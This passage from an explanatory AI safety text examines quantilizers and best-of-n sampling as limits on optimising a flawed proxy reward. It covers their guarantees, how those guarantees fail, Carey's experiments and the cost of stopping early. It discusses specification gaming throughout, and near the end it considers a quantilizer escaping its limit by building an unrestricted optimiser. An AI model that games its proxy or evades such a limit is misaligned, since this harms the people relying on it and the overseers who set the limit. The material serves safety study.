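Quantilizers apply the same idea to choices in general. Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed them in a paper for a 2016 workshop. A quantilizer ranks the base policy's possible actions by proxy reward, keeps the top fraction q, and picks among those at random in proportion to their base probabilities. Each action it keeps becomes at most 1/q times as likely as under the base policy, so the expected harm is at most 1/q times the base policy's. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced Taylor's work, no strategy with this guarantee does better. This is because, if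 no action's probability may rise by more than a factor of 1/q, giving the full increase to the highest-scoring actions yields the highest expected proxy reward.

In the three-answer example, a quantilizer reaches its highest true value, 0.880, when it keeps the top 51 per cent. This removes the second answer and multiplies the probabilities of the other two by the same factor. Exponential reweighting peaks lower because it multiplies the probability of the bad third answer by more than that of the first. A quantilizer that keeps less than about the top 6.4 per cent also does worse than the base policy.

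In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) apply the same argument to cases where a developer trusts the proxy's average error under the base policy. If that error is at most c, a quantilizer overestimates its chosen action by at most c/q on average. A developer who can tolerate an average overestimate of r should therefore set q to c/r. They ask where the trusted base policy and the value of c would come from. They also caution that lowering q may appear to improve results until the system fails, possibly without warning.

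### How the guarantee fails

Even a long record without a catastrophe leaves the base rate uncertain. After m independent trials without one, the 95 per cent upper limit on the base rate is about 3/m. Ten thousand such trials therefore justify only n = 3 at a tolerance of one in a thousand, and n = 1,000 would require three million. These figures also assume that the developer would recognise any catastrophe that occurred in the trials and that users will send similar prompts after release. People who deliberately look for dangerous prompts can raise the base rate far above its measured value.

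The tolerance has to cover all the choices a system makes over its whole period of use. With a base rate of one catastrophe per million answers, a chatbot that gives a million answers would produce an average of one catastrophe even without optimisation, and up to a thousand at n = 1,000.

A quantilizer that filters each choice separately gives less protection when harm depends on a sequence of choices. Suppose an agent makes 20 choices, each between two equally likely options, and one exact sequence is catastrophic. The base policy follows that sequence about once in a million attempts. A quantilizer that keeps the top half of the options at every step always takes the higher-scoring option, so it would follow the catastrophic sequence every time if that sequence contained the higher-scoring option at each step. If it instead ranked complete sequences and kept the top half, it would at most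 double the original chance. But ranking complete sequences also limits how strongly the agent can favour good plans. Keeping the top thousandth of 20-step plans makes any plan at most 1,000 times as likely as under the base policy, which is an average increase of only 1.41-fold per step.

These guarantees depend on a safe base policy. If 1 per cent of the base policy's answers are catastrophic, the bound on the chance of catastrophe at n = 100 is 100 per cent, so it gives no protection. The guarantee is also weak when ordinary actions often do great good or great harm. Suppose half of them are worth +100 and half −100, so the base policy averages 0. Its expected harm is 50, and the guarantee allows a quantilizer with q = 0.5 to double that. If the proxy scores the harmful half higher, the average falls to −100 without breaking the guarantee. MIRI acknowledges that quantilizers behave poorly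 in such cases and in repeated games.

*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) splits true reward into the stated reward and an unstated remainder, and assumes that the remainder averages at least −k under the base policy. If the remainder can never be positive, a quantilizer's true reward is at least its stated reward minus k/q. If the remainder can be positive without limit, large benefits can offset large harms in the average. The best guarantee then comes from either imitating the base policy or fully optimising the stated reward, rather than from anything in between. If the possible harms are also unlimited, only imitation has a guarantee.

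He tested quantilizers trained on human demonstrations in three simulated tasks. A car had to escape from a valley, a one-legged robot had to hop forward, and a pinball player had to score without trapping the ball between two bumpers. The quantilizers beat systems that fully optimised the proxy in all three tasks. They clearly beat plain imitation only in the hopping task at q = 0.01, and did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two. Only the pinball task met the conditions for the guarantee. A shortage of demonstrations may have contributed to the weaker results, since the top 1 per cent of the 380 recorded pinball games is about four games.

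A quantilizer might also avoid its own limit by building a system that optimises without one. MIRI argues that it would seldom do so if the base policy seldom does. Demski and Garrabrant object that a quantilizer has no particular reason to preserve its method when it improves itself or builds new agents. Both points can be true. The chance that a quantilizer builds such a system is at most 1/q times the chance that its base policy does, which is reassuring if the base policy answers customers' emails but much less so if it imitates AI engineers.

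### Why some optimisation can beat none

Despite these failures, Goldilocks' law suggests that some optimisation can be better than none. Marklund and colleagues start with a random choice among the policies that look best to someone who knows nothing about the environment or the designer's wishes. They then reweight these policies exponentially by proxy reward, where λ is the optimisation pressure. They prove that some proxy and some positive λ improve on the random choice, however little the proxy conveys about the true reward. The only substantial condition is that the starting policies sometimes differ in true value.

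The proof uses a proxy equal to the true reward multiplied by a small number η, plus independent random noise. At λ = 0, the slope of the true-value curve is η times the average variance in true value among the starting policies. This is positive, so a small enough amount of optimisation must help.

The proof doesn't show how small that amount has to be, because it uses only the slope at zero. The gain may also be negligible. Suppose one starting policy is worth 1 and another is worth 0, and nobody knows which is which. With η = 0.01 and noise with a standard deviation of 1, even unlimited optimisation raises the average by less than 0.003 from its starting value of 0.5.

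The proxy in the proof is also unusually well behaved, because its errors are unrelated to true value. But Gans's proxy, with a weight of only 0.3 on true value, does harm at every positive λ. Goldilocks' law is therefore a reason to look for a limited amount of optimisation that helps, but a developer still needs evidence that such an amount exists for their proxy.

### What stopping early costs

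Every limit on optimisation gives up some possible benefit, as Karwowski and colleagues' angle-based stopping rule did. For best-of-n, the benefit lost through caution is usually small compared with the risk avoided. Suppose answer quality follows a normal distribution, the base rate of catastrophe is one in a million, and the proxy ranks ordinary answers perfectly but prefers catastrophic ones. The table gives quality and loss in standard deviations of answer quality.

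| n | Average gain in quality | Chance of catastrophe | Loss at which the last tenfold increase in n stops being worthwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 1 in 100,000 | 171,000 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1 in 10,000 | 10,800 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1 in 1,000 | 815 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 1 in 100 | 68 |

Each tenfold increase in n multiplies the risk by ten but adds less quality than the one before. If a catastrophe would mean a loss of 5,000 units, the developer should go from 10 draws to 100 but not from 100 to 1,000. Stopping at 100 gives up less than a quarter of the gain available at 1,000 and avoids nine-tenths of the risk. With a more realistic proxy, the case for stopping would be stronger if the proxy ranked ordinary answers less well, and weaker if it gave catastrophic answers low scores.

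Stopping early is most clearly worthwhile when the harm would be irreversible and the developer has no independent way to notice it. A developer that can detect a decline within days and restore the previous model can reasonably optimise closer to the estimated turning point. It can also raise its limit after correcting the goal, provided the correction hasn't merely hidden the fault.

Limiting optimisation sacrifices much more of the benefit when the aim is to do something the base policy almost never does, because the limit restricts how far the probability of any answer can rise, whether the answer is excellent or terrible. If the base policy would propose a working cure for a disease once in a billion attempts, best-of-n with n = 1,000 finds it at most once in a million. For such tasks a strict limit could remove nearly all of the benefit, so a developer would need a better proxy or a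 more capable base policy, and would have to establish the safety record of any new base policy.
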